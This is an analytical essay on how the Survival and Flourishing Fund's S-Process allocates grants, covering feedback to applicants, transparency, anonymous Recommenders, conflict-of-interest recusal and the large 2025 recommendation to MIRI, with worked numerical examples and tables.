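SFF has good reasons to collect applications and judge them together. Suppose a funder with $100,000 gets a decent proposal in January and an excellent one in May. If the funder decides on each as it arrives, the January group may get everything. To avoid this, the funder has to guess how good the rest of the year's proposals will be. In a round, the funder can compare both proposals before dividing the money. The S-Process depends on this because the app compares the value of giving the next dollar to each organization.

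Funders that decide separately can also pay for the same thing twice. SFF faced this risk in 2023, when many groups applied to both its round and Lightspeed Grants. Lightspeed set its amounts first, and SFF then used them in its own process so that no group would get too much by accident.

The other reason is that the evaluators are busy, and it is easier to ask them for a few intense weeks than to keep them on call all year. A round also lets them discuss the same applications at the same meetings.

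Rolling decisions may be possible at a similar scale. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals with about $10 million to give, promises a final answer within eight weeks. Even if the case for rounds is convincing, it doesn't require limiting them to one a year, since SFF used the same basic method when it ran two.

Going back to two rounds a year wouldn't necessarily require more Recommenders. The last half-year round had six, and the annual rounds of 2024 and 2025 had twelve each. SFF could split the twelve into a spring group and a fall group, and each Recommender would read about half as many applications.

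The price is that each application would have six readers at a time instead of twelve, which sounds serious in a process where one enthusiast can be enough. Suppose each Recommender independently has a 10 percent chance of being excited about a given project. With twelve readers, the chance that at least one of them is excited is

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 72\%$$

With six, the chance is 47 percent. But an applicant who fails in the spring can try the other six in the fall, which brings the chance over the whole year back to 72 percent, and about two thirds of the eventual winners get their money half a year earlier.

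Real Recommenders influence one another, so the true numbers would differ. SFF would also have to recruit and run meetings twice, and Tallinn would have to decide in the spring how much to hold back for the fall. Rejected applicants would have to reapply, though they could reuse most of their first application and fix what they thought had gone wrong.

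## What applicants and the public are told about decisions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives feedback only to organizations that it has recommended for funding in a round. Its March 2026 FAQ rules out feedback "of any kind" for other applicants, so a rejected applicant who wants to do better in the next round has to guess what went wrong.

Some groups that SFF has already funded also get no feedback. A Speculator may approve a Speculation Grant for an organization that then gets no further money in the round. Under the rule's wording, that organization counts as an applicant without a recommendation.

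The FAQ gives no reason for the rule, but a likely one is lack of time, which is also why the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets Recommenders skim applications. In its information for 2026 applicants, SFF invites comments on its theme-round announcements but warns that its staff probably can't answer them all.

It's unclear how old the rule is. Zvi Mowshowitz's outline of the 2024 round lists a step in which organizations receive feedback, around the time the money goes out. He doesn't mention whether rejected organizations received it too.

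No applicant seems to have complained publicly about SFF's silence. The nearest complaint, *hamp's shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about EA Funds, a separate grantmaker. In it, hamp describes getting a generic rejection email that also asked for feedback on the application process. The criticism of SFF is therefore an inference from its published rule, and its strength depends on how much SFF could reasonably tell people.

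### Why there are few reasons to pass on

In a conventional grant program, a committee discusses a proposal, votes on it and can write down the reasons for a rejection, whereas the S-Process produces numbers. According to Mowshowitz, the app uses these numbers to have the Recommenders take turns giving $1,000 to the application each of them values most, given what it has already received, until every Recommender's budget is gone.

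An application gets nothing if it never reaches the top of anyone's list. Mowshowitz estimates that around $1 million depends on his own decisions, which would be 1,000 turns of $1,000 each. Suppose his last $1,000 went to an application he rated 8. One he rated 7 would get nothing from him, and the honest explanation, that other applications were slightly better, would be of little use to the applicant.

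This was probably common in 2024. Mowshowitz placed most organizations in the middle of his ranking. He knew his money would run out before he had funded every organization that quickly stood out, so he didn't spend much more time on the rest. He writes that many worthwhile charities got no funding.

No single person knows the whole reason for a rejection. The three members of the Freedom Track discussed applications only with each other, so none of them could have explained why the other nine Recommenders turned down a project. There may be even less to explain at the first screening, where an application fails if none of about 40 Speculators chooses to fund it. Some of them may never have opened it.

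Still, some of the reasons are short and useful. Mowshowitz sharply lowered his ratings for programs that bring new people into the field and for "meta" projects, which support other projects instead of working on a problem directly, because he thought the field was short of money and time and expected other Recommenders to favor such projects anyway. This would tell a training program that a clearer budget or a better organization chart wouldn't have persuaded him.

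He also held back on some groups he admired. He thought METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, did great work, but he preferred to save most of his money for groups that would struggle to raise it elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell a small grant made for that reason from one made because he doubted the group.

The numbers could also be useful feedback. This made-up example has three rejected applicants in a round where nobody had money left for anything rated below 8.

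| Applicant | Highest rating from any Recommender | Average rating | What the applicant could conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 | 6 | Most of the panel likes the project, so it is worth applying again |
| B | 7.9 | 0.7 | One person nearly funded it, and a new panel might |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | Other funders are a better bet |

Under SFF's rule, none of the three would learn which row it was in, although the app holds the ratings. There are good reasons not to send out exact figures, since many ratings come from a single quick reading, and in a track of three people an exact number could reveal who gave it. A rough band, such as "close", "middling" or "far off", would avoid most of these problems and take almost no time once the software could produce it.

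### What short feedback would cost

Written comments would take longer. If we again assume that 500 groups apply, 150 reach the round and 88 get money, then 412 applicants are rejected, 62 of them in the round.

| Who gets a note | At 5 minutes each | At 30 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 62 that fail in the round | 5 hours | 31 hours |
| All 412 rejected applicants | 34 hours | 206 hours |

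If twelve Recommenders shared the 62 longer notes, each would spend about two and a half hours on them, slightly less than one of their meetings takes. Careful notes for all 412 would take one person about five weeks full-time. Even at $100 an hour, that work would cost about $21,000, or 0.06 percent of the money recommended in 2025, so SFF's difficulty would be finding people who had read the applications and had time to write the notes.

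The lack of feedback also wastes applicants' time. If 30 percent of the 412 apply again and spend ten hours each on the new version, and honest feedback would persuade one in five of these not to reapply, giving it would save applicants about 250 hours.

Evaluators are harder to find than applicants, so this estimate assumes that an hour of their time is worth four hours of an applicant's. The 206 hours spent on careful notes are then equivalent to 824 applicant hours, far more than the notes save. The five-minute notes take the equivalent of 137 applicant hours and are worth writing.

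The estimate leaves out the time evaluators would save by not rereading hopeless applications, and any improvement in resubmitted applications. It also leaves out good projects that might give up because of a careless remark. But the gap between the two versions is large enough to suggest that SFF should send a line or two, perhaps picked from a list of common reasons, rather than a paragraph.

### Disputes and coaching

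Feedback can start arguments. The risk from any one note is small, but a funder that sends many notes takes it many times. If each note has a chance *d* of causing a public row or a legal threat, the chance of at least one among *n* notes is

$$1 - (1-d)^n$$

If each note has a one in 1,000 chance of causing trouble, the chance that at least one of 412 notes does so is 34 percent. In a small field, a badly worded sentence can also damage relations between people who will meet again. Standard phrases would lower the risk because they would give an angry applicant no tactless remark to quote.

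Feedback may also teach applicants to please the evaluators without improving their work. Many applicants in 2024 had already adapted to what Mowshowitz published about the S-Process in 2021, though he doesn't regret publishing it.

His experience shows that applicants respond to what they learn about evaluators. But they learned it from a public blog, so withholding feedback didn't prevent the coaching. The effect of feedback also depends on its content. If a group hears that a Recommender couldn't verify its main result, it can add evidence, which improves the application rather than just making it more flattering.

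Changing panels also make feedback less useful, since the next Recommenders might not care about the faults that bothered the last ones. This is a good reason not to rebuild a project around one person's comment. The change of panel matters less for faults that would put off any reader, such as an incomprehensible plan, and some Recommenders return from year to year.

The worry that feedback coaches applicants to please evaluators doesn't explain very well why SFF gives feedback only to successful applicants, who can use it the same way and have good reason to apply again. Saving time and avoiding disputes explain the rule better, because SFF has fewer notes to write and people who have just received money are less likely to argue.

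SFF's rules also leave room for informal feedback. According to its 2025 announcement, Recommenders may share their own inputs "privately or publicly in any form", as long as they protect the other Recommenders' anonymity and respect applicants' privacy. A Recommender could therefore tell a friend at a rejected organization how they scored it, while an applicant who doesn't know any Recommenders has nobody to ask. There's no public record of how often such conversations happen, but a short official note to every applicant would at least reduce the advantage of knowing a Recommender.

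Other donors may also learn more than the applicant does. In its 2026 information, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reserves the right to show applications to other Funders who might be interested. It promises not to share materials "or our evaluations further" without permission, which seems to let those Funders see the evaluations too.

### What the public can and can't see

SFF publishes a lot about the grants it recommends and almost nothing about the decisions behind them.

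| Subject | Published | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funded organizations | Names, amounts, receiving charities, Speculation Grants, Matching Pledges | The amount each one asked for, and the reasons for the grant |
| Rejected applicants | Nothing | Names, numbers and reasons |
| Recommenders | The names of those who agree, and each track's total | The other names, and how much money each person directed |
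| Objections | Asterisks for Disendorsements | Who objected, and why |
| Conflicts of interest | Nothing for individual grants | Which Recommenders declared a conflict |
| Tallinn's adjustments | The fact that he could make them | Which amounts he changed, and by how much |

SFF has a good reason to keep the names of rejected applicants private, because a public rejection might scare off other donors, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of rejections.

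Without the names of rejected applicants, outsiders can't tell whether an organization missing from a grant list was rejected or didn't apply. Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian group that works on AI policy, got $171,000 in 2024, doesn't appear in the 2025 announcement, and is listed at $532,000 for 2026 on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's home page. Simplex, an AI research group, is listed at $74,000 in 2024, is missing in 2025, and is listed at $647,000 in 2026. At least four other organizations followed the same pattern. If SFF rejected these groups in 2025, results depend heavily on the year's panel and budget, but if the groups didn't apply that year, their absence isn't evidence about SFF's judgment.

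The announcements also omit some Speculation Grants. According to Mowshowitz, well over 100 charities entered the 2024 round with a Speculation Grant, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for that round has only 71 entries that show one. So about 30 or more groups apparently received at least $10,000 each, got no recommendation, and were left out of the table.

The totals also leave these grants out. In 2024, SFF reported $0.85 million in early payments that exceeded its final recommendations, all of which went to seven organizations listed in the table. In 2025, the figure was $0.59 million, again all to seven listed organizations. Neither announcement shows how often Speculators back projects that Recommenders then reject.

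#### Purposes and results

In 2025, SFF described the purpose of all 88 recommendations as "general support", sometimes adding the name of a project or researcher. Charities like general support because they can spend it where they need it most. But the public can't see what the Recommenders hoped a grant would achieve, so it's hard to judge later whether the grant worked.

SFF has no reporting requirements for grantees, and its FAQ states that it generally "does not track grantee activity after a grant". SFF says it only makes recommendations, so any reporting is up to the entity that pays the grant.

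Recommenders look at past work when an organization applies again, but some groups take one grant and never return. If a Recommender backed several of these groups, SFF has no systematic way of knowing whether those were good choices. Neither do outsiders, who can't see which Recommender backed which grant.

#### Adjustments and objections

Readers cannot identify Tallinn's final adjustments from the table. In each of the 88 lines for 2025, the amounts from the three tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender add up to within $1,000 of the total, so any change he made by hand must be included in those amounts.

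The public can't tell why SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, received a recommendation of exactly $1.5 million ($1,423,000 from the Main Track and $77,000 from the Freedom Track). The round total could be the amount SecureDNA requested, the result of a change by Tallinn, or a coincidence. Publishing the size of each request would rule out some of these explanations.

Disendorsements are the only visible sign of disagreement about particular grants. Only three of the 168 recommendations in the 2024 and 2025 tables have the asterisk that marks a disendorsement, and those three total $816,000, or 1.5 percent of the money. The one in 2024 was for $119,000 to the Charter Cities Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new cities with their own rules. All of that money came from the Freedom Track, and two Recommenders disendorsed the grant.

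A donor who sees those two asterisks can't tell whether the objectors thought the grant would do harm or only waste money, which call for very different reactions. One sentence from each objector, unsigned if necessary, would make the warning far more useful. The small number of asterisks also doesn't prove that Recommenders mostly agreed, since someone who dislikes a project can give it a low rating without objecting.

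### Anonymous Recommenders

SFF names only the Recommenders who agree to be named. Six of twelve agreed in 2024 and nine of twelve in 2025.

| Track | Named in 2024 | Named in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Freedom | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Fairness | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The public can't find out how much money the anonymous Recommenders directed. If everyone in a track had directed an equal share, and each of the twelve had contributed equally to the synthetic average, the anonymous members would have accounted for about 49 percent of the money in 2024 and 31 percent in 2025. The true figures could be quite different, since Tallinn lets the Recommenders he trusts more direct more money.

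The case for letting recommenders stay anonymous is strong. They turn down projects run by people they may later work with or ask for a job. If their names are public, disappointed applicants can blame them and future applicants can lobby them. Some good candidates would refuse to serve if they had to be named, and SFF might have lost up to half of its 2024 panel if it had required this.

SFF discourages people from trying to work out who the anonymous members are. It calls such attempts disrespectful to people who gave their time on the condition of anonymity.

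Applicants can't judge whether an anonymous Recommender understood the subject of their application, and outsiders can't check that Recommender's ties to the organizations that received money. SFF could reduce the first problem without naming anyone, for example by describing a Recommender as "a biosecurity researcher at a university". In a field this small, the description would have to be vague to protect the person's anonymity.

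SFF Recommenders could also give applicants feedback anonymously, as reviewers for academic journals routinely do. A Recommender could write two unsigned sentences, although applicants might sometimes recognize the writer from the opinions.

### What Recommenders choose to publish

SFF allows Recommenders to share their inputs, but they have so far shared much less than they could. A Recommender could publish a full set of ratings and comments, leaving out anything that would expose a colleague or an applicant's private information. With several such sets, outsiders could see where Recommenders disagreed and which projects had depended on a single supporter.

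Mowshowitz has made some use of this freedom. His account of the 2024 round explains how he ranked applications, including his discount for training programs, and he announced a second post listing charities for donors to consider. He planned to keep that post purely positive and leave out any organization he had nothing helpful to write about. Any group could also ask to be left out.

This is considerate and gives donors a useful list. But a rejected group missing from it learns only that he either had no praise for the group or thought it wanted privacy. His general remarks help such groups more, because they explain preferences that affected many applications. They cover only one of the twelve Recommenders, though, and the others don't have to write anything.

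### The list of further opportunities

SFF also publishes lists of organizations that could use more money than Tallinn provided. It published one after the 2024 round, according to its announcements page, and another after the 2025 round. The lists are for other donors, but they give some applicants information they wouldn't otherwise get.

For the 2025 list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) simulated budgets $5 million and $15 million larger than the actual one. In the simulation, SFF allocated the first $5 million using the functions that Tallinn had already entered for trusting each Recommender, and divided the other $10 million among the Recommenders in proportion to those functions. SFF then listed only recommendations of at least $100,000 or at least 10 percent of the organization's base request.

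The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, which isn't in the main 2025 table, would have received $360,000 of the first $5 million. It now knows it came close and can show the figure to other donors. Manifold for Charity, which received Manifund's grant in 2024, isn't in the main table either and would have received $580,000.

Few rejected applicants get this kind of encouragement. Of the 55 entries, 51 involve an organization or host charity that also appears in the main table. The other four account for $1.4 million of the $14.2 million listed in the larger scenario. Donors therefore learn mostly which successful applicants could use more money.

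Unless SFF left it out for some other reason, a group missing from the list would have received less than $100,000 and less than a tenth of its base request even if the budget had been 44 percent larger. That is a fairly strong hint to try other funders first. SFF has already run the simulation, so it could include this information in the rejection email with almost no extra work.

The hint is about one panel in one year, so it isn't final. In 2025, Non-Trivial Ventures, another of the four exceptions, would have received just $20,000 of an extra $5 million and $90,000 of an extra $15 million. In 2026, it received $315,000.

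## The rule on Recommenders' conflicts of interest

One enthusiastic Recommender can be enough to win a grant, so the choice of Recommenders strongly affects who gets money. Tallinn has had the most influence over that choice.

### How SFF picks Recommenders

Mowshowitz, who served in the second round of 2021, says Tallinn picked people he thought would do the job well and asked whether they were willing. Tallinn then chose the final group using a few rules of thumb and some randomness, aiming for a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning people. The other donors could give input or leave the decision to him.

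SFF has since opened part of its search for Recommenders to the public. For 2026 it invited people to suggest candidates for the three theme rounds and for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, and it listed the expertise it wanted for each. The list did not include the Main Track, which has the largest budget. In its 2026 information, SFF promises that Recommenders for the theme rounds will have relevant backgrounds.

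Many Recommenders work in the field they assess, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund's home page calls them "independent assessors". Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were both Recommenders on the Main Track in 2025, when the institute was an applicant. People who can judge a plan for AI safety research have probably done such research themselves, and so have shared offices, employers or papers with others who do it.

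SFF could hardly solve this by inviting only people without ties. Twelve Recommenders and 150 applications make 1,800 pairs. If just 2 percent of those pairs involve a serious tie, the round has 36 conflicts, and the chance that a given Recommender has none is

$$0.98^{150} \approx 5\%$$

These figures are invented, but they show why a funder in a small field would let people with conflicts of interest serve while recusing them from the applications those conflicts affect.

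### Declaring, voting and stepping aside

Mowshowitz gives the only detailed public account of SFF's rule, and it describes the second round of 2021:

1. Recommenders look through the list of applications and declare their conflicts.
2. At the first meeting, the group votes on every declared conflict. It votes again if a new one comes up later.
3. A Recommender with a conflict may answer questions about the organization but otherwise stays out of the discussion.
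4. That Recommender can't give the organization any money, though the others still can.

Another former evaluator, summarizing the S-Process from memory, also mentions disclosure and conflict-of-interest policies but gives no details. Applicants would look for a rule on SFF's S-Process page or in its general FAQ, but neither mentions conflicts of interest, though the S-Process page does cover the number of Recommenders and the Funder's final say. SFF may have a written policy that it gives only to Recommenders. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has published a summary of its own conflict-of-interest policy on its website.

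It's also unclear whether the 2021 rule still applies. Zvi Mowshowitz's outline of the 2024 round includes no step for handling conflicts. But he kept that account short to avoid repeating what he had written in 2021, so the omission is only weak evidence that SFF dropped the rule.

The vote has a clear advantage over letting Recommenders judge their own conflicts. Mowshowitz wasn't sure at first that he needed to stay out of the decision on Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong. The group decided that he did, and he later agreed.

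However, a vote can only cover the conflicts that somebody raises. Outsiders might notice an undeclared tie, but not if the Recommender is anonymous. Voters also have a reason to be lenient, since anyone who counts a colleague's friendship as a conflict can expect their own friendships to be treated the same way.

### Where the line falls

Without a public definition, applicants have to work out from a few cases which ties count.

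| Tie between a Recommender and an applicant | Treatment in 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| Close friend on the staff, plus regular use of the organization's website | The group found a conflict (Mowshowitz and Lightcone) |
| Knowing and trusting the people involved | Apparently allowed, and often helpful |
| Current employer or colleague | No case described, but presumably a conflict |
| Former employer | Unknown |
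| Housemate | Unknown |

Mowshowitz wrote a lot on LessWrong, knew the team well and had long been a close friend of one member, Raymond Arnold. He later thought of another reason to stay out. Lightcone wanted to provide offices, meals and practical help to people doing useful work, and he was at least roughly in the group that would benefit. A rule limited to friends and employers would not cover this kind of interest.

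The second row is based mainly on Ought, which was building AI tools to help with research. Mowshowitz didn't know its staff and at first suspected its work was harmful. Much of his colleagues' support seemed to come from knowing the people there. Ought got $542,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), so at least one person who was free to fund it did.

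SFF could not easily make the rule much stricter. If having met an applicant's staff at a few conferences counted as a conflict, the people best able to evaluate the application would have to leave the discussion. But housemates and recent employers are easy to define, and SFF could explain how to handle them in two sentences.

### What recusal changes

Mowshowitz says that recusal matters "less than you'd think it would", because other Recommenders can still fund the organization. For example, in a simplified round, Recommenders A and B have $1 million each, and A spends first. Organizations X and Y can each use $600,000. A likes X best, then Y, then Z, but has a conflict of interest with X. B likes Y best, then X, then W.

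| Organization | No recusal | A is recused from X | A is recused, and B sees no value in X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | $600,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Y | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Z | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| W | $800,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

If A may fund X, A fully funds it and gives the remaining $400,000 to Y. B then gives Y the last $200,000 it can use and the rest to W. If A is recused from X, A fully funds Y instead and gives the rest to Z. Y then needs nothing more, so B fully funds X and gives the remaining $400,000 to W.

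So X gets $600,000 whether or not A is recused. Recusing A only frees A's money for Z, A's third choice, while W, B's third choice, loses money.

Recusal affects X in the last column, where A is its only supporter. Grants that depend on one conflicted Recommender are the most likely to be favors, so the rule applies to the right grants. But the only person who understands an unusual but excellent project may well have worked with its founder, and the rule blocks that grant too.

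The real app is more complicated and has Recommenders take turns, but taking turns wouldn't change what X gets in this example. With A recused from X, A and B fill Y with $300,000 each, leaving B with $700,000, enough to fill X.

The size of B's budget does matter. With only $600,000, B would have $300,000 left after helping to fill Y, and X would get half of what A would have given it. Differences like this are realistic, since the largest amount directed by a Recommender in the 2021 round was about twice the smallest.

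Mowshowitz himself was recused from the decisions on Lightcone and the Median Foundation. Lightcone still got $880,000, in two grants from different donors, although its head, Oliver Habryka, was also on the panel. Mowshowitz would happily have funded it and believes his recusal cost it a decent amount. He considered his recusal from the Median Foundation decision completely necessary. The foundation probably got nothing, because it isn't on SFF's published list of grants, which add up to the full $9.6 million that he says the round allocated. This doesn't show whether he was its only potential supporter.

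Other Recommenders could easily make up for lost support in 2021 because money was plentiful. Mowshowitz says that any of them, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. By 2024 he couldn't fund every organization that quickly stood out to him. An organization that loses its main supporter in a round like 2024's has to compete for money that the other Recommenders would otherwise spend on their own favorites. The 2024 round had twice as many Recommenders, which would offset some of the loss.

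### A missing number in the average

The Synthetic Mean Recommender, which SFF used in 2024 and 2025, raises the question of how the average should treat a Recommender who isn't allowed to fund a particular organization. This question didn't exist in 2021.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 and 2025 announcements don't explain what happens to a conflicted entry. The software could count it as zero, leave it out, or use the number the conflicted person entered.

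This table assumes a panel of twelve in which everyone without a conflict rates an organization 6 and everyone with a conflict would rate it 10.

| Conflicted Recommenders | Average if they count as zero | Average if the software leaves them out | Average if their ratings count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 |

Counting a conflicted Recommender's rating as zero would penalize an organization for being well connected, while using the rating would let Recommenders steer money to organizations they aren't allowed to fund. Leaving the rating out avoids both problems and is the obvious choice, but SFF hasn't said publicly that it does this.

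The difference would be small for most organizations, since the average directed about a tenth of the money in 2025. But a few depended on it heavily. FAR AI, a research organization, got $676,000 of its $919,000 that way.

Even under the best option, a recused Recommender could still give the organization a small advantage by underrating its competitors. Changing one competitor's rating from 6 to 0 would lower that competitor's average by half a point.

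### Influence without a vote

Recusal doesn't stop a Recommender from answering questions, and the answers can greatly change how much money an applicant gets. In 2021 Mowshowitz asked a question about the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes small grants to support the effective altruism movement. The discussion cleared the matter up for a colleague, who then funded the fund generously. It received $699,000, far more than Mowshowitz thought wise. He had no conflict and wasn't trying to help the fund, but a conflicted Recommender answering a question could have as much effect by choosing which facts to mention.

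Banning such answers would be worse, since the conflicted person often knows the most. Recommenders also can't always persuade one another. Mowshowitz strongly objected to funding the AI Objectives Institute, which he thought would do harm, and the institute still got $485,000.

Negative comments may have more influence than positive ones. Mowshowitz recalls several organizations that some people at first meant to fund but others considered harmful, and many of them received nothing. A vague remark about an organization's competence could also hurt it badly. A Recommender who works for a competitor could therefore harm an applicant's chances, and the public account of the rule doesn't specify whether competing with an applicant counts as a conflict.

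Early in 2021, any Recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). A veto didn't stop the funding, but it kept the grant off the endorsed list. The next panel unanimously gave up this power because its members wanted the list to be complete and worried that not using a veto would look like approval. Recommenders can now register a weaker objection, a Disendorsement, which is marked with an asterisk and doesn't hide the grant.

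Recommenders can also speak to Tallinn outside the meetings as much as they like, and SFF's announcements list no exception for organizations from which they are recused. In 2026 SFC also asked organizations it had funded or worked with for their opinions on some proposed grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's description of the advisory panel.

#### Trading favors

Recusal can't prevent Recommenders from helping each other's organizations. Suppose Recommender A works with organization X and Recommender B works with organization Y. A can't fund X but can fund Y, and B can do the reverse, so both organizations can get money without either Recommender breaking the rule.

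This can happen without any bargain. A and B may sincerely admire each other's work, which could be why both are on the panel. Since SFF doesn't publish individual allocations or recusals, an outsider couldn't tell admiration from a trade.

The worry about favors is an inference from the rules, and there is no public evidence of such trades. Mowshowitz saw plenty of chances to act strategically in 2021, but he praises his colleagues for trying not to and for cooperating honestly. They had some incentive to behave well, because Tallinn could cut the budget of anyone who abused the process, or not invite them back.

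SFF could make the rule easier to check by publishing the number of recusals beside each grant. Donors would see how many Recommenders had recused themselves without seeing their names, although in a small field the number might sometimes help people identify an anonymous Recommender.

### The advantage of being known

Mowshowitz's complaint about insiders goes beyond conflicts of interest. In 2021 he listed ten things that would help an applicant get money, whether or not he approved of them, and one was to associate with insiders without creating a clear conflict. An applicant therefore does best as a respected acquaintance of several Recommenders, because a stranger has nobody to vouch for them and a Recommender who is a close friend may have to recuse themselves.

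Contacts save Recommenders hours of checking. They also help applicants hear about SFF and learn what Recommenders look for, and Recommenders are comfortable with people they know. It seemed to him that applicants with credible ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, got the benefit of the doubt.

As evidence, he notes that most of the money in that round went to organizations with effective altruist branding in the titles of their applications. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he doesn't say what share of the applicants had such branding. If most of them did, an unbiased panel would have produced the same result. He was also only one of six Recommenders, and he says he disagrees deeply with the movement. But he generally admired the panel, which makes his account harder to dismiss as a grudge.

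The best reply is that insiders do know more. Suppose a Recommender evaluates 100 projects by people they know and 100 by strangers, and in each group half the projects deserve a 10 and half deserve a 0. The Recommender can tell which of the familiar projects are excellent, but can't tell the strangers' projects apart, so they give each of those a 5. If the bar for funding is 8, 50 of the familiar projects get funded and none of the strangers' projects do.

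The Recommender in this example has been fair and has turned down 50 familiar projects. Ignoring personal knowledge would make the decisions worse, since the Recommender would have to give all 200 projects a 5. But the 50 strangers with excellent projects still miss out, and a conflict-of-interest rule would not help them, because the Recommender has no conflicts.

More checking would help the Recommenders. Mowshowitz suggested in 2021 that assistants should investigate every organization before the Recommenders began, then answer questions and look more deeply into the grants likely to be large. He worried that this would favor whatever assistants find easy to evaluate, but expected the extra time to be worth it. If a day of an assistant's work cost $500, spending a day on each of 150 applications would cost $75,000, or about 0.2 percent of the money recommended in 2025.

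Outsiders sometimes get large grants. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear war, had made a mistake in estimating the probability of such a war, which it corrected after Mowshowitz discussed it with them. Mowshowitz thought some of the criticism held an outsider to a stricter standard than insiders faced. The group still got $979,000, the third-largest total in the round.

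Emergent Ventures India, which funds talented people, received $115,000 after Mowshowitz encouraged it to apply. Although it was outside the effective altruist world, it too benefited from being known, because Mowshowitz already admired the judgment of Tyler Cowen, the economist behind it.

### Whether new panels help outsiders

SFF's nearest reply to the complaint is its assurance to rejected applicants that a new round will probably bring different readers.

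The published names partly support this. None of the three people named on the Main Track in 2024 appears among the four named in 2025. But the three people named in both years each returned to the same specialized track, so an applicant who relied on the Freedom Track would have had both Mowshowitz and Watson as Recommenders two years in a row. Some members are anonymous, so the true turnover could be higher or lower.

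New Recommenders help an outsider only if some of them know organizations that their predecessors didn't. Suppose each Recommender has a 2 percent chance of knowing a given outsider's work. A panel of twelve then has a 22 percent chance of including someone who does. With one main round a year and an entirely new panel each time, the outsider would have to apply for three years to raise that chance to 52 percent. A well-known group that each Recommender has a 40 percent chance of knowing is almost certain to be known to someone on the first panel.

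Choosing Recommenders from other circles should work faster than merely replacing them, and the first year of the Fairness Track suggests that it can. The 2024 table has nine entries without a Speculation Grant, five of them for university groups. Applicants without one normally need a Recommender's help to be considered, so someone on the panel probably brought these into the round. None of the nine got money from the Main or Freedom Tracks, but eight got a total of $1.87 million from the Fairness Track, 83 percent of everything that track recommended.

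The table doesn't show whether the Recommenders already knew these groups. If they did, the new track funded a different set of insiders, which still spread the money more widely than before. The effect didn't last in the same form. In 2025, the six entries without a Speculation Grant got a total of $5,000 from the Fairness Track.

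## Grants to organizations connected to Recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) names some of its Recommenders, so anyone can look up which grants organizations received while people connected to them were on the panel. The 2021 recusal rule left the rest of the panel free to fund these organizations, so such a grant isn't evidence that a rule was broken.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

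The largest recent case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's fundraising page (2025) lists Malo Bourgon as chief executive and Nate Soares as president. Both were Recommenders on the Main Track in 2025, when MIRI got the third-largest recommendation in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table. The fund's table for 2024, when neither was a named Recommender, shows a much smaller recommendation for MIRI.

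| Recommended by | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main Track | $0 | $46,000 |
| Freedom Track | $54,000 | $1,561,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |

Bourgon and Soares can't have directly given their own institute more than $46,000, the total it got from the six people on the Main Track, unless Tallinn later cut the track's figure by hand. If the two were recused, the whole $46,000 came from the other four. The Freedom Track, where neither of them sat, supplied 97 percent of the money.

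The app takes account of what an organization already has, so someone who would have given MIRI $500,000 if nobody else did might give it nothing once the Freedom Track had put in $1.5 million. The zero from the Synthetic Mean Recommender and the small sum from the Main Track therefore don't necessarily mean that most of the panel thought little of MIRI.

This pattern isn't unusual. Nine organizations with totals above $300,000 got more than 90 percent of their money from the Freedom Track in 2025 and nothing from the average. PIBBSS, a research program, had almost the same split as MIRI, with $12,000 from the Main Track and $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track.

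MIRI is also a receiving charity for half of the $593,000 that SFF recommended for the Eisenstat Research Program, $251,000 of which came from the Main Track. MIRI was one of the program's two receiving charities in 2024 as well. SFF's published material does not establish whether Bourgon and Soares had to stay out of a decision on a project that their employer hosts.

### Why the recommendation grew thirtyfold

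The growth of the 2025 round explains only a small part of the increase in MIRI's funding. If MIRI had kept its 2024 share of all the money, it would have received about $98,000. The Freedom Track grew faster than the round as a whole, from $3.29 million to $13.99 million, but a constant share of that track's money would have been about $230,000, roughly a seventh of what MIRI received.

The size of the track's budget probably also counted against organizations with large funding needs. In 2024 Zvi Mowshowitz, who was on the Freedom Track in both years, wrote that he was confident MIRI's people deserved support, but that "their needs exceeded my budget". He also thought MIRI could make its case to other donors, so he held back, as he did with METR. He still saw value in small contributions to such groups as a sign of endorsement.

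The three Freedom Recommenders directed an average of $1.1 million each in 2024 and $4.7 million each in 2025. MIRI's $1.56 million would have exceeded the average Recommender's budget in 2024 but used only a third of it in 2025. Funding from the same track to METR, which neither Bourgon nor Soares runs, also rose from $2,000 to $265,000. This fits the idea that the track could now afford groups it had passed over, although the tables don't show which Recommenders funded either organization.

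MIRI also asked for matching money, which the algorithm rewarded. The announcement doesn't give the size of the boost, but the 34 recipients with comparable entries in both years give a rough idea of it.

| Recipients with entries in both years | Number | Median 2025 amount as a multiple of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a Matching Pledge in 2025 | 17 | 2.6 |
| Without one | 17 | 1.6 |

The gap could be partly due to which organizations opt in, since a group needs other donors to make a pledge worthwhile. Even if the boost caused the whole gap, MIRI's increase would still stand out. The next largest increase was about twelvefold, for SecureDNA, which had no Matching Pledge.

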